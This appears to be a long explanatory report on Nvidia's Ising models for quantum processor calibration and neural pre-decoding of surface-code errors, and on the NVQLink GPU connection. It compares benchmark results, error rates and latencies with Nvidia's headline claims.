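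Ising's zero-shot win therefore matters less to a lab with a modest collection of labelled plots. In April 2026, such a lab could have got far better diagnoses from Gemini or Claude than from Ising. If it wanted to keep its data in-house, it could have used Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with no special training in quantum calibration.

Nvidia switched from Qwen to Gemma for the next version, released on 23 July 2026. Its documentation, *Ising Calibration 1.5 31B BF16*, gives a diagnosis score of 86.9 with examples and a zero-shot mean of 74.5, almost the same as the previous version's. Nvidia's post on the release put the improvement with examples at 86.68 percent. Nearly all of that improvement came from replacing Qwen, since version 1.5 and the ordinary Gemma model both have a mean of 81.2 across the three tasks tested with examples. Nvidia's training raised Gemma's score for extracting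 parameters from 76.9 to 85.0 but lowered its score for explaining results from 80.6 to 71.7. On diagnosis, the two models differ by two plots.

Nvidia's training still helps when a lab has no examples to give the model, raising Gemma's zero-shot diagnosis score from 62.1 to 76.5. The new training set matches the old one in size and in its split between prompts with and without examples, so the caution about familiar experiments probably applies here too.

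Version 1.5 is slightly smaller than the first version, but it uses all 31 billion of its parameters at every step, about ten times as many as before. To make it easier to run, Nvidia released a compressed copy that fits on a single GPU or a DGX Spark, Nvidia's desktop AI computer. Nvidia's *Ising Calibration 1.5 31B NVFP4* (2026) reports a mean score of 71.0 for this copy without examples and 80.3 with them.

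All the general-purpose models in these comparisons have had successors since April. Nvidia describes version 1.5 as competitive with leading closed models and mentions Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. But the score tables in Nvidia's public benchmark repository cover only the April models, so readers can't use them to tell whether Ising has kept up.

### Mistaking failure for success

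When models misread a calibration plot, they usually judge the result too favourably. Cao and colleagues found that 85 percent of the errors they analysed on the diagnosis task were cases in which a model reported success for a failed experiment. On the broader classification task, the models classified 61 percent of results from experiments with poorly chosen settings as expected behaviour. Every general-purpose model scored below 10 percent on this task for 24 of the benchmark's 87 outcome types, and all 24 were types of failure.

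The researchers attribute the bias to a lack of specialist knowledge. Some failures are obvious, such as a missing dip in a scan of the circuit used to read a qubit. The paper breaks down four models' results by experiment, and all four diagnosed every plot of that kind correctly. Other failures look much like successes. The same models scored between 20 and 33 percent on one set of Ramsey plots, where the problem might be beating or a scan that ended too early.

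GPT-5.4 made an extreme error of this kind on an experiment meant to find the best pulse shape by locating the point where two fitted lines cross. The qubit hadn't responded at all, so the data were random scatter and the crossing was meaningless. GPT-5.4 called the fit unreliable, but in response to separate prompts it extracted a crossing point of −0.0117 and declared the calibration a success.

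An agent could catch this mistake by refusing to use any number from a fit that the model considers unreliable. The same rule would have caught Gemini's error on the beating plot. Ising is well suited to this check because judging fits was its best task. But the rule works only if the model judges the fit correctly. In another case, GPT-5.4 approved both the fit and the calibration even though the measurements were clean and the fitted curves clearly missed them.

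A false success is usually worse than a false alarm, because it puts a wrong setting into the machine and later experiments build on it, while a false alarm only takes the time needed to repeat a measurement. If an agent had to read ten plots in a row, with an independent 75 percent chance of reading each one correctly, it would get all ten right only about 6 percent of the time. With a 90 percent chance per plot, it would get all ten right about 35 percent of the time.

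Those figures are too pessimistic for everyday use, because QCalEval deliberately contains more failures than successes and an agent can repeat doubtful measurements. The paper also reports the bias for all models together, without a separate rate for Ising. Still, the figures show why a score in the seventies isn't enough for a machine to run unattended. Nvidia's *ising-calibration-1-35b-a3b* (2026) advises experts to validate the model's outputs before acting on them, as does the documentation for version 1.5. Nvidia's technical post from April, by contrast, promises automated calibration "with minimal human oversight".

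### From days to hours

In its April announcement, Nvidia said that agents using Ising Calibration could cut calibration time "from days to hours". It didn't name a processor, describe the old procedure or give a measured time. QCalEval can't support the claim because it tests answers about saved plots and doesn't measure how long calibration takes.

A lab where physicists still adjust each qubit by hand stands to save much more time with Ising Calibration than one that uses conventional calibration software. Google, for example, was already using such software in 2019 to keep its Sycamore processor calibrated in a few hours a day.

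The largest gain reported by an Ising user comes from Atom Computing, an American maker of neutral-atom machines. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported on 1 December, in *英伟达发现Groq 3 LPX意外适合量子计算* (2026), that the company had deployed an Ising-based agent to automate calibration and improved performance on the task 15-fold. If that refers to the time for a full calibration, three days of work would take about five hours, which fits Nvidia's claim well. But Phoenix doesn't say what improved 15-fold or what the company compared it with. The figure could also refer to the time for one step or the number of adjustments the agent makes in a day.

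Aegiq, a British company that builds photonic quantum computers and belongs to Nvidia's programme for start-ups, is more concerned with saving its specialists' time. According to The Quantum Insider's *Aegiq Uses NVIDIA Ising AI for Photonic Quantum Computer Calibration* (2026), calibration usually requires specialists, which the company considers unworkable for machines with thousands of components. Aegiq runs Ising on a DGX Spark as part of an agent, extending the model's use to photonic hardware, which QCalEval doesn't cover. However, saving specialists' time doesn't necessarily get a machine ready sooner.

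Other users have described using Ising but have not shown that it saves days. *IQM Introduces AI-Based Calibration for Scalable Quantum Systems* (Ur Rehman, 2026) reports that IQM, a Finnish maker of superconducting processors, announced agents that use customised Ising models to calibrate many qubits in parallel. IQM gave no figure for the time saved. Northwestern University said only that such tools "could significantly reduce" the time needed to diagnose and tune quantum systems.

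Q-CTRL, an Australian company that sells quantum control software, uses Ising to interpret two-dimensional measurements and its own software to decide how to respond. Quantum Computing Report's *Q-CTRL Integrates NVIDIA Ising to Scale Physics-Informed Quantum Autonomy* describes how the company's automatic start-up routine tuned a 21-qubit processor with no prior information about it. The article also mentions a 50-fold reduction in communication delays between the conventional computers, not in calibration time.

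Even a well-documented saving wouldn't necessarily be due to Ising, because an agent can work through the night and calibrate several qubits at once whichever model interprets the plots. *GPT-5.6 Sol Automates Qubit Calibration at MIT* (Cross, 2026) reports that MIT's Engineering Quantum Systems Group cut months of manual effort by automating the calibration of superconducting qubits with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. QuEra's *AI Laser Locking for Quantum Computers* describes an agent with a much narrower job. It restores lasers to their correct frequency in seconds, and it also tuned them to a fifth of their previous noise.

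Nvidia's claim is therefore plausible for labs that still do much of this work by hand, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. Measuring what Ising itself contributes would require timing the same agent on the same processor with Ising, with a general-purpose model and with ordinary curve fitting.

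## How does Ising Decoding correct errors, and how much does it gain?

Some errors remain however well a lab calibrates its processor, and the decoder has to find them in the syndrome. Most are easy to find because a single data qubit flips or a single helper qubit gives a wrong reading, which changes only the nearest checks. Occasionally, several errors occur close together and form a chain with more than one plausible explanation. In Ising Decoding, a small neural network on a GPU corrects the easy errors, and a conventional decoder, normally PyMatching on a CPU, handles the rest. Engineers call the network a pre-decoder because it runs first and can't correct every error.

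The April release included two pre-decoders for the surface code, Fast and Accurate. Nvidia researchers compared five networks, numbered 1 to 5, and later added a much larger sixth. Fast uses the design of Model 1, with about 0.9 million parameters, and Accurate uses the design of Model 4, with about 1.8 million. The first Ising Calibration model is almost 20,000 times larger than Accurate, but it can take seconds to read a plot, while a decoder has only microseconds to process its data.

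### From syndrome to correction

The network works with changes in the syndrome, not the raw readings. If a data qubit flips in round 7, the readings of the checks beside it are different from then on. Recording only the changes marks the error once, in the round when it first appeared. Physicists call these marks detection events. Stacked by round, they form a three-dimensional block, which measures 13 by 13 by 13 cells for thirteen rounds of a distance-13 patch.

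Each kind of error leaves its own pattern in the block. A flipped data qubit in the middle of the patch produces two events side by side in the same round. A wrong reading produces two events at the same position in consecutive rounds, because the check's result changes and then changes back. A faulty gate between a data qubit and a helper can produce two events that differ in both position and round, as Gao, Xu and colleagues explain in *QuantiSpect* (2026), a paper on a rival pre-decoder.

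The pipeline turns these events into a correction in four steps.

1. The network takes in the block of events, together with a map of where the checks are and whether each one touches four data qubits or two.
2. For every cell, it outputs four probabilities: that the data qubit there suffered a bit flip, that it suffered a phase flip, and that a check of either type gave a wrong reading. Software turns the probabilities into yes-or-no predictions.
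3. The software works out which detection events the predicted errors would have caused and cancels them. If a prediction is right, its events disappear. If it is wrong, new events can appear in the block, which give PyMatching a chance to repair the mistake.
4. PyMatching pairs up the remaining events, or connects them to the edge of the patch, in the way that requires the least unlikely set of errors. The software then combines both sets of corrections. A qubit that both stages flipped counts as not flipped.

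Nvidia's *AI Predecoder with CUDA-Q Realtime*, a guide to running the pipeline, includes output from an example run with a distance-13 patch and 104 rounds. The block had 17,472 places where an event could occur. The network reduced the average number of events from 931 to 16, a drop of more than 98 percent.

### Small blocks and large patches

The network is convolutional, a type that programmers have long used to recognise images. Each layer slides small filters over the block and calculates a new value for every cell from the 27 cells in the 3 by 3 by 3 cube around it. With one layer, a cell's result depends on its immediate neighbours. Every further layer extends the range by one cell in each direction. The width of the region that can influence a result, called the receptive field, is therefore

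*R* = 1 + 2 × (number of layers).

Fast has four layers and a receptive field of 9. Accurate has six layers and a receptive field of 13.

Since the filters are the same everywhere, the network has no fixed input size. An isolated flip in the middle of a distance-31 patch produces the same local pattern as one in a distance-9 patch, so the same filters can correct it. Nvidia trained Model 1 on blocks of 9 by 9 by 9 cells and ran it on patches up to distance 31. Near the edges, some checks touch only two data qubits, and the map in the input lets the network account for this. The researchers found that training on blocks larger than the receptive field did not help, while training on smaller blocks made the network worse on large patches.

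With this design, the network generally can't fully correct a chain of errors longer than its receptive field. Such chains are rare, and PyMatching takes the whole block into account.

A GPU can calculate many cells at once, which keeps the network's running time low as patches grow. A distance-31 block has about 14 times as many cells as a distance-13 block, but Model 1 took only 2.6 times as long to process it. The time also doesn't depend on the number of errors, because the GPU does the same arithmetic for every block of a given size.

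PyMatching, by contrast, slows down as events become denser, because it has to compare ways of pairing them and a crowded block offers far more. Gao and colleagues say the time this kind of decoder takes can grow by up to the cube of the event density. In Nvidia's measurements, doubling the physical error rate multiplied PyMatching's time by 2.2 to 3.2, depending on the distance. At the higher of the two error rates Nvidia timed, a block took about 22 times as long at distance 31 as at distance 13. Removing events before PyMatching starts therefore saves the most time on large, noisy patches.

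### Training on simulated errors

To train the network, Nvidia needed blocks of events labelled with the errors that caused them. A simulator can supply those labels because it inserts the errors itself, whereas nobody can look at a real quantum processor's data qubits during a computation to see which ones flipped.

Nvidia's simulator used a standard noise model with one setting, the physical error rate *p*. An error followed each two-qubit gate with probability *p*, and idle qubits had errors at the same rate. Preparation and measurement failed slightly less often. According to Nvidia's *Ising-Decoder-SurfaceCode-1-Fast Overview* (2026), the released Fast model trained on 6.3 billion simulated examples, which the software generated as needed and then discarded.

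The researchers trained at *p* = 0.006, close to the surface code's threshold of about 0.007. Noisier blocks contain more events, so the model can learn more from each one.

Different errors can have exactly the same effect, so raw simulator labels would have given the network conflicting answers for the same pattern of events, with no basis for choosing between them. For example, bit flips on all four data qubits around a phase-flip check leave the encoded information unchanged, so flipping three of them is equivalent to flipping only the fourth. Nvidia's software rewrites the labels so that each group of equivalent errors has one standard form, preferring the one with fewer flips.

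Timing causes a similar problem. If a data qubit fails at the very end of round 7, no check can register it until round 8. Labelling the error as round 7 would train the network to make corrections before there was any sign of a fault, so the software moves the label to round 8. The researchers apply further rules to data errors that a wrong reading hides for a round. They credit these label improvements and newer GPUs for much of their gain over earlier pre-decoders.

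Several pre-decoders came before Nvidia's. Christopher Chamberland, who led the Nvidia work, had already combined fast local decoders with a global one in a 2023 paper with four other researchers, and the Ising models reuse its way of arranging the events on a grid. Gicev, Hollenberg and Usman (2025), in *Fully convolutional 3D neural network decoders for surface codes*, also put a three-dimensional convolutional network in front of PyMatching and trained it on simulated noise. The Nvidia team claims only that, as far as they know, theirs is the first AI pre-decoder to both lower the logical error rate and save time once the network's own running time is included.

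### One case in full

Nvidia timed the Model 1 network on one of its GB300 GPUs and PyMatching on one of its Grace CPUs. The test used a distance-21 patch with a physical error rate of 0.006, decoding one block of 21 rounds at a time.

| Stage | Microseconds per round |
|---|---|
| PyMatching alone | 29.95 |
| Network on the GPU | 1.87 |
| PyMatching after the network | 11.30 |
| Whole pipeline | 13.17 |

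The pipeline is 2.27 times as fast as PyMatching alone, cutting the wait for the whole block from about 629 microseconds to 277. It also lowers the logical error rate by a factor of 1.33.

The CPU accounts for 86 percent of the remaining time. Even a network that took no time would raise the speedup only to 2.65, so a faster GPU would make little difference. A more thorough network reduces PyMatching's time somewhat. PyMatching needs 8.43 microseconds after Model 5, which has 7.1 million parameters, but this larger network itself takes 5.06 microseconds, so the total is slightly worse.

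PyMatching's time also falls by much less than the number of events. At distance 13 and an error rate of 0.003, Model 1 cut PyMatching's time by 61 percent, while the example run with the same settings removed 98 percent of events. The CPU probably has to do some of its work no matter how few events are left. If so, making the pipeline much faster would require a different second stage, perhaps one on another kind of chip.

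At 13.17 microseconds a round, the pipeline is also far slower than a superconducting processor, which finishes a round in about one microsecond. The researchers describe their running times as "of order" one microsecond, but this understates their totals for Model 1, which range from 3.7 microseconds at distance 13 with the lower error rate to 33 microseconds at distance 31 with the higher one. These totals leave out the time to move data between the chips, which the researchers estimate to be negligible.

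Nvidia's technical post from April also projects that Fast could process a distance-13 patch in 0.11 microseconds per round. The projection assumes 13 GPUs working on different stretches of a 1,000-round run at the same time, and it covers only the network. PyMatching would still have to process what the network left, so a lab would need to spread that work over many CPU cores as well.

### Gains and losses

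The next table gives Nvidia's results for three networks, each compared with PyMatching alone. The first number in each cell is the speedup for the whole pipeline, and the second is the factor by which the logical error rate fell. A number below 1 means the pipeline was slower or less accurate than PyMatching alone.

| Distance | Physical error rate | Model 1 (as in Fast) | Model 4 (as in Accurate) | Model 5 |
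|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.003 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 1.32 | 0.61 / 1.83 |
| 13 | 0.006 | 1.83 / 1.27 | 1.72 / 1.76 | 1.48 / 2.08 |
| 21 | 0.003 | 1.88 / 0.70 | 1.76 / 1.31 | 1.36 / 1.73 |
| 21 | 0.006 | 2.27 / 1.33 | 2.50 / 2.28 | 2.22 / 2.96 |
| 31 | 0.003 | 1.98 / 1.37 (est.) | 1.97 / 3.02 (est.) | 1.44 / 3.89 (est.) |
| 31 | 0.006 | 2.75 / 1.44 | 3.42 / 3.21 | 3.06 / 4.66 |

At distance 13 and the lower error rate, all three pipelines are slower than PyMatching alone. With so few events, PyMatching alone finishes in 3.38 microseconds per round, while the smallest network takes 2.40 microseconds before PyMatching can start. Model 1 is worse on both counts in this case.

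Its accuracy is even worse at distance 21, where a gain of 0.70 means 43 percent more logical errors. The researchers attribute this to training at an error rate of 0.006, where ordinary noise supplies most of the examples, while failures at 0.003 come from unusual combinations that hardly ever appear in training. They expect that extra training at low error rates would help. The larger networks don't have this problem at any distance in the table, though their advantage at those distances is also smaller at 0.003 than at 0.006.

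The pre-decoder's advantage will probably shrink as hardware improves, because PyMatching gets faster as errors become rarer. The best processors already have error rates of about 0.001, while the lowest rate Nvidia timed is 0.003, so the advantage on those processors is probably smaller than any in the table for the same distance. The researchers argue that early error-corrected machines will have fairly high error rates and will need distances of 21 or more to compensate, which is where the pre-decoder does best. Whether they are right depends on how quickly hardware improves and how large the patches people want to run are.

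### What a gain in accuracy is worth

A lower logical error rate is most valuable if it lets an engineer use a smaller patch. The researchers fitted a formula to PyMatching's results that makes it possible to check this:

*p*_L ≈ 0.01938 × *d* × (116.95 × *p*)^((*d* + 1)/2),

where *p*_L is the logical error rate. At a physical error rate of 0.003, going from distance 11 to 13 cuts the logical error rate by a factor of about 2.4. A pre-decoder would have to deliver at least that much to make a distance-11 patch as good as a distance-13 one. Model 4's gain of 1.32 falls well short. It would let a program run about a third longer before failing, but it wouldn't save any qubits.

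A threefold gain at distance 31 would be enough for a distance-29 patch to perform as well as a distance-31 patch with PyMatching, saving 240 of 1,921 physical qubits, or about 12 percent.

The researchers use the same formula to argue for speed over accuracy. Suppose a program needs a logical error rate below one in ten billion and the hardware's error rate is 0.001. Distance 19 isn't quite enough, so the engineer has to choose 21, which gives a logical error rate 4.39 times lower than the target. A faster decoder could then make four times as many logical errors without forcing a move to distance 23. By this reasoning, even Model 1's loss of accuracy at distance 21 would often not require a larger distance. However, the slack varies between programs, and a program that only just meets its target has none.

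### Where the headline numbers come from

In its announcement, Nvidia described the decoding models as "up to 2.5x faster and 3x more accurate than pyMatching". The two numbers come from different models on patches of different sizes. Fast was 2.5 times as fast at distance 13, while Accurate was three times as accurate at distance 31, both at an error rate of 0.003. Nvidia's technical post gives both measures for both models only at distance 13:

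| Released model | Speed gain | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.5 | 1.11 |
| Accurate | 2.25 | 1.53 |

These are much better than the results for the same distance and error rate in the table of gains and losses, where Model 1 had a speed gain of 0.91. Nvidia's *CUDA-Q QEC 0.6 Enables Real-Time QEC with NVQLink* (2026) describes the test that produced the 2.5. The pipeline decoded 104 rounds at a time instead of 13. A GPU has some overhead every time it runs a network, however small the block, and a longer block spreads that overhead over more rounds. With Fast, the pipeline took 2.1 microseconds per round, compared with 3.7 for Model 1 in the 13-round test.

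The PyMatching baseline also changed between tests. A 2.5-fold speedup to 2.1 microseconds per round implies that PyMatching took about 5.2 microseconds in this test, compared with 3.38 in the other. Measured against 3.38 microseconds, Fast's speedup would be 1.6-fold.

Long blocks can delay a running program. In the example run, the answer came an average of 216 microseconds after a 104-round block was complete, and a T gate would have to wait that long. A superconducting processor would also produce a new block about every 104 microseconds, so the pipeline would need to process at least three at once to keep up. It can do that in principle, since Nvidia's set-up runs eight copies of the network, but the example run was much less demanding, with a new block only every 2,000 microseconds.

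The accuracy figure has a weaker basis, because the researchers extrapolated Model 4's gain of 3.02 at distance 31 and an error rate of 0.003. By their formula, PyMatching's logical error rate there is about 3 in 100 million, so simulating enough failures to compare two decoders would take an enormous number of runs. The measured gains at smaller distances show no clear trend towards 3. They were 1.71 at distance 5, 1.90 at 9, 1.32 at 13, 1.17 at 17 and 1.31 at 21. Nvidia reports the threefold gain in its announcement and technical post without mentioning any extrapolation.

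In measurements at distance 31 and an error rate of 0.006, Model 4 was 3.42 times as fast as PyMatching and 3.21 times as accurate, which would have supported the claim on both speed and accuracy. But a processor that noisy would be a poor choice for a patch of 1,921 qubits, because PyMatching's logical error rate would still be about 0.2 percent by the researchers' formula.

Nvidia claims larger gains for Fast in the model's documentation than in the announcement. The documentation gives a logical error rate at least 2 times lower than PyMatching's, and up to 4 times lower at distance 31. But Nvidia's technical post reports a gain of 1.11 for the same model at distance 13, and Model 1's gain never exceeded 1.44 in the researchers' tests. The documentation's numbers look more like those of Model 5, which is eight times larger.

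Some of these differences may come from the noise used in training. According to Nvidia's developer page, the release is for a noise model called SI1000, which imitates a superconducting chip by giving each type of operation its own error rate. The researchers' tables use nearly the same rate for all operations. A lab considering Ising would do better to test the models at its own distance and error rate than to rely on the headline figures.

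### Correlated matching

All the gains so far are over PyMatching's standard mode. This mode is fast, but it discards some information by decoding bit flips and phase flips separately, since a single fault often causes both. PyMatching's correlated mode runs the matching twice. If the first pass finds a bit flip somewhere, the second treats a phase flip at the same place as more likely. This lowers the logical error rate but takes 2.2 to 4.6 times as long at the distances and error rates in the table.

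All five smaller networks make correlated matching less accurate when placed in front of it, because of the errors they leave behind. When the pipeline fails, the remaining errors usually form a chain that stretches more than halfway across the patch. Any decoder that looks for the shortest explanation will then complete the chain, so a better second stage can't prevent the failure.

The researchers therefore built Model 6, with 42.6 million parameters and a receptive field of 17. It improved the accuracy of correlated matching at distances 5, 9 and 13 at every error rate they tried. From distance 17 upwards it made accuracy slightly worse, and the gap grew as the error rate fell. The pipeline's speed ranged from 0.66 times that of correlated matching alone, at distance 13 and the lower error rate, to 3.54 times, at distance 31 and the higher one. The researchers think a larger network would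 fix the accuracy, and that they could then train a small network to imitate it (distillation), but they haven't yet shown that this works for decoding.

At an error rate of 0.006 and distances of 13 or more, Model 5 followed by *standard* PyMatching was both faster and more accurate than correlated PyMatching alone. At distance 21, the combination took 13.5 microseconds per round, compared with 92.3 for correlated PyMatching. A lab with noisy hardware that now uses the correlated mode for its accuracy would gain far more from switching than the headline figure. Model 5 isn't one of the two networks Nvidia released, but the company published the training software, which lets users choose the network's size.

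### Learning the noise

PyMatching requires the probability of each kind of error. It gives every possible error a weight, equal to minus the logarithm of its probability, and searches for the explanation of the events with the lowest total weight. Wrong probabilities lead it to choose the wrong explanations. Labs can measure these probabilities in separate experiments, but the probabilities drift along with everything else in the machine.

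Nvidia's researchers built a second network that estimates the probabilities from the syndrome. It takes many samples of two consecutive rounds and outputs 25 numbers that describe the noise. Fifteen cover the ways a two-qubit gate can fail, six cover errors on idle qubits, and four cover preparation and measurement. Fixed formulas convert the 25 numbers into weights for PyMatching. The formulas are the same for every patch of distance 5 or more, so a network trained at distance 21 or 31 can also be used on smaller patches.

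In simulations, standard PyMatching with the estimated probabilities was almost as accurate as with the true ones. Correlated PyMatching was sometimes slightly more accurate with the estimates. This can happen because its two-pass method is approximate, so the true probabilities aren't necessarily the best input for it.

A processor could keep its decoder up to date this way without stopping for calibration, because error correction constantly produces syndrome data. But the method gives only one set of 25 numbers, averaged over the whole patch, even though some qubits on a real chip are much worse than others.

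The noise estimates also don't improve the pre-decoder pipeline. When the researchers applied the second network to the events left over after Model 5, to give PyMatching better edge weights for them, accuracy got slightly worse. The cause is again the long chains that correlated matching handles badly, since no change to the edge weights makes the shortest explanation of such a chain the right one. The estimates could still help by providing more realistic noise for training pre-decoders.

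### Tests by other groups

Researchers at the University of California San Diego tested the pre-decoder on distance-9 surface codes. Quantum Computing Report's *Evaluating Neural Pre-Decoding with NVIDIA Ising* says they found a logical error rate 1.66 times lower and a PyMatching stage up to 2.12 times faster. Nvidia's researchers reported the same accuracy gain for Model 4 at that distance and an error rate of 0.006. The speed figure covers only the PyMatching stage, which runs after the network, so it doesn't show whether the whole pipeline saved time.

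EdenCode, a company with early access to the software, applied the same kind of network to repetition codes, which are simpler than surface codes and protect against only one type of flip. Quantum Computing Report says the logical error rate fell by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0, and the matching stage ran seven times as fast. Of the six network sizes EdenCode tested, the smallest, with 50,000 parameters, helped at distance 3 but made results worse at distance 9, while the largest, with 7.1 million, helped at every distance tested. This agrees with Model 1's losses in Nvidia's own tests and suggests that labs will need larger networks as their patches grow.

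Both groups are on Nvidia's list of organisations deploying Ising Decoding. Gao and colleagues, who work mainly at Chinese research institutes and companies, are not on it, and they had a rival design, QuantiSpect, to promote. They ran QuantiSpect and Nvidia's two models on the same four A100 GPUs at distances from 5 to 23.

Nvidia's filters combine space, time and all of a layer's channels. Gao and colleagues split most of this work between separate space and time filters, plus a combined filter that needs less computation, because data-qubit errors and measurement errors are partly independent. Their network has 0.66 million parameters, compared with Accurate's 1.8 million, and needs about a third of the arithmetic. It matched Accurate at moderate and large distances, and both had a threshold of 0.769 percent. A deeper version, with a receptive field of 21 and 1.18 million parameters, had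 a threshold of about 0.80 percent and made 31 percent fewer logical errors than the smaller network at distance 23.

Gao and colleagues kept Nvidia's training procedure and changed only the network, so their result is good evidence that the method works outside Nvidia. It also shows that the released models are easy to improve on. The smaller network won't necessarily be proportionally faster, because GPUs handle large, uniform calculations more efficiently than many small ones.

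Nvidia, EdenCode and Gao's group all measured accuracy on simulated errors. For the released Fast model, Nvidia's test data came from the same noise model as the training data, which makes it an easy test. Real processors have uneven qubits, signals that leak between neighbours, and bursts of errors like the ones Google recorded. A mismatch between simulated and real noise would also hurt PyMatching if the weights it assigns to possible errors were wrong, so the pre-decoder's advantage could shrink or grow on real hardware. According to Nvidia's product page, the models are built for a depolarizing noise model, in which errors occur at random and no type is more likely than another. A lab with different noise can describe it to the training software and train its own version.

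### Logical gates and other codes

In these tests, the Ising models also performed only the simplest task, protecting a stored logical qubit. To perform a gate between two logical qubits, a surface-code computer usually merges their patches and then separates them, a method called lattice surgery. The merged patch has a different shape and different edges, so the network would need extra input channels to describe it. Nvidia's technical post presents the decoders as scaling "all the way to lattice surgery", but Nvidia's researchers list lattice surgery as future work.

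Codes without a regular grid are harder to handle. The San Diego group also worked on bivariate bicycle codes, the family that includes IBM's code with 12 logical qubits in 288 physical ones. These codes have checks that connect distant qubits, so a filter that covers only nearby cells misses much of the pattern. The group used a different kind of network, which cut the logical error rate 14-fold at the lowest error rates they tried but did not help at higher ones. They plan to try networks that follow the code's connections.

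On 21 July 2026 Nvidia released its next decoder, a pre-decoder for colour codes. The checks in these codes cover regions of a grid that can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Colour codes make some logical gates easier than the surface code does, but they are harder to decode. The new network, ColorCode 1 Fast, has 17 layers and about 2.9 million parameters, and it runs before Chromobius, an open-source colour-code decoder. Nvidia says the network is small enough to run efficiently on a GPU, but that a larger one would lower the logical error rate further.

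## How are quantum processors connected to GPUs, and has the connection worked?

Nvidia tested Ising Decoding on simulated syndromes. On a working machine, the syndrome starts as analog signals in the control electronics, which are usually built around FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. To decode on a GPU, a lab has to send the syndrome out of those electronics and get the result back before the next operation that depends on it.

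### One round trip

A survey by researchers at AMD, Riverlane, IBM and other companies divides the total delay into six parts. Tang, Alavisamani and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Decoding for Quantum Error Correction*, write it as a sum:

total delay = readout + syndrome formation + transport + waiting + decoding + application.

Suppose a superconducting machine has reached a T gate and needs the decoder's answer to continue.

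1. The controller sends a microwave pulse to each helper qubit, digitises the signal that comes back and decides whether it means 0 or 1.
2. It gathers the results, which may come from many separate control units, into the syndrome for that round.
3. An FPGA in the controller sends the syndrome over a cable to a network card in the GPU's host computer, and the card writes it into the GPU's memory.
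4. The data wait if the GPU is still busy with earlier rounds or needs later ones to complete a block.
5. The GPU runs the decoder.
6. The GPU sends the result back. The controller combines it with the measurement from the T gate, works out whether the qubit needs a corrective gate, and sends the pulses.

The machine repeats the first three steps every round but needs a correction only at certain points. In a sample program from Nvidia, the quantum processor sends each round's syndrome to the GPU and continues running, then requests the correction once at the end.

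A slow answer makes a program both longer and less accurate. While a logical qubit waits, it goes through more rounds of error correction, each with a small chance of a logical error, so the risk grows in proportion to the wait. Google's distance-7 patch had a logical error rate of 0.143 percent per round. At that rate, a wait of 57 rounds, like the delay Google measured at distance 5, would add about an 8 percent risk of a logical error.

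### What NVQLink specifies

*Platform Architecture for Tight Coupling of High-Performance Computing with Quantum Processors* distinguishes two ways of attaching a quantum processor to conventional computers. In the first, a supercomputer occasionally hands part of a calculation to the quantum processor. It can treat the processor as a separate machine, and a modest connection is often enough. In the second, conventional computers handle decoding and continuous recalibration, which the quantum processor needs to work properly. NVQLink is for the second, and its designers count the GPU computer as part of the quantum machine.

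The design connects a GPU computer, called the real-time host, to the quantum machine's own controller over a network. Nvidia supplies a free circuit design that controller makers can load onto their FPGAs. It packages data in a standard Ethernet format that lets the network card read and write GPU memory directly, so the host's CPU doesn't have to handle each packet. The rest of the network uses equipment that data centres already buy.

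Nvidia considered putting the controller on a card inside the GPU computer, which would have removed the cable. But a computer has only a few card slots, and a large quantum processor needs many control units. A network can connect these units through switches, and the cable and its transceivers add only nanoseconds of delay.

Nvidia extended its CUDA-Q software so that a quantum program can call a function on a GPU or CPU and use the result. Without this, programmers often have to connect the quantum and classical machines through web-style requests, which are far too slow for error correction. Nvidia also proposes emulating the control electronics in software so that people can develop these programs without booking time on a quantum machine.

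NVQLink leaves most of the controller unchanged. Dozens of controller designs are in use, most of them proprietary, and they differ in how they shape pulses, read qubits and schedule operations. A controller maker can add Nvidia's network circuit without showing Nvidia the rest of its firmware, but it still has to write the software that translates CUDA-Q programs into instructions for its hardware.

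The NVQLink architecture also sets no maximum delay, minimum data rate or network layout. Nvidia offers a fast example and lets other companies build their own versions. This makes NVQLink easy to adopt, but buyers can infer little about a product's speed from its NVQLink support. They would still need timings for its specific controller, host and decoder.

Nvidia also leaves users to handle lost data. Most networks resend missing packets, but Nvidia's designers chose not to, because a resent packet would arrive at an unpredictable time and could delay the ones behind it. They rate Nvidia's 100-gigabit cables at less than one wrong bit in 10^15, so a cable running at full speed would have an error at most about once every 2.8 hours. A program that runs for days would have to handle a few. Users can number the packets to detect a loss or send each packet more than once.

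### Four microseconds without a decoder

Nvidia measured the link's round-trip time with an AMD FPGA, an Nvidia network card and an Nvidia workstation GPU. The FPGA sent the GPU a packet containing the current time, and the GPU sent it straight back. The FPGA then compared the time in the packet with the time it returned. According to Nvidia, the round trip took 3.84 microseconds on average over 1,000 samples, and the slowest took 3.96.

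The measured time covers the FPGA's network circuit, the cable, the network card and the GPU's handling of the packet, in both directions. The test had no qubits and the GPU made no calculation, so the time excludes reading qubits, forming a syndrome, decoding and sending a control pulse. Nvidia therefore measured only transport, one of the six parts in the survey.

The delays varied little, with a standard deviation of 35 nanoseconds. That consistency is as useful as the low average, because a controller has to schedule its pulses in advance. But Nvidia left out a short warm-up period with longer delays. The test also covered only 1,000 packets, which a superconducting machine sending one per round would send in about a millisecond, so it can't rule out rare delays that would matter in a long program.

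The packets were also small, each carrying 32 bytes of content. That is enough for one round of a distance-15 surface-code patch, which produces 224 bits. The test measured delay rather than how much data the link can carry. For capacity, Nvidia points to existing Ethernet equipment, which offers 400-gigabit-per-second links and 256-port switches.

Those speeds look adequate for early machines. A distance-31 patch has 960 helper qubits, so at a million rounds a second it produces just under one gigabit per second. A hundred such patches would fit on a single 400-gigabit link. Some decoders work better when they also receive data on how clear each reading was, which raises the output from 1 bit per helper qubit to perhaps 16 in each round. The same hundred patches would then produce about 1.5 terabits per second and need four links. Nvidia's estimate for decoding is about one terabit per second.

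*Xanadu AMD Backline* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a competing link from AMD and Xanadu, a Canadian quantum computing company. The link's delay is similar to Nvidia's, at under 3 microseconds on standard CPUs. The two figures may not cover the same steps, so the difference of a microsecond is weak evidence of which link is better.

A faster link would hardly help Ising Decoding, because the link's four-microsecond delay is less than 2 percent of the 216-microsecond delay in Nvidia's example run.

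### Quantum Machines' controller

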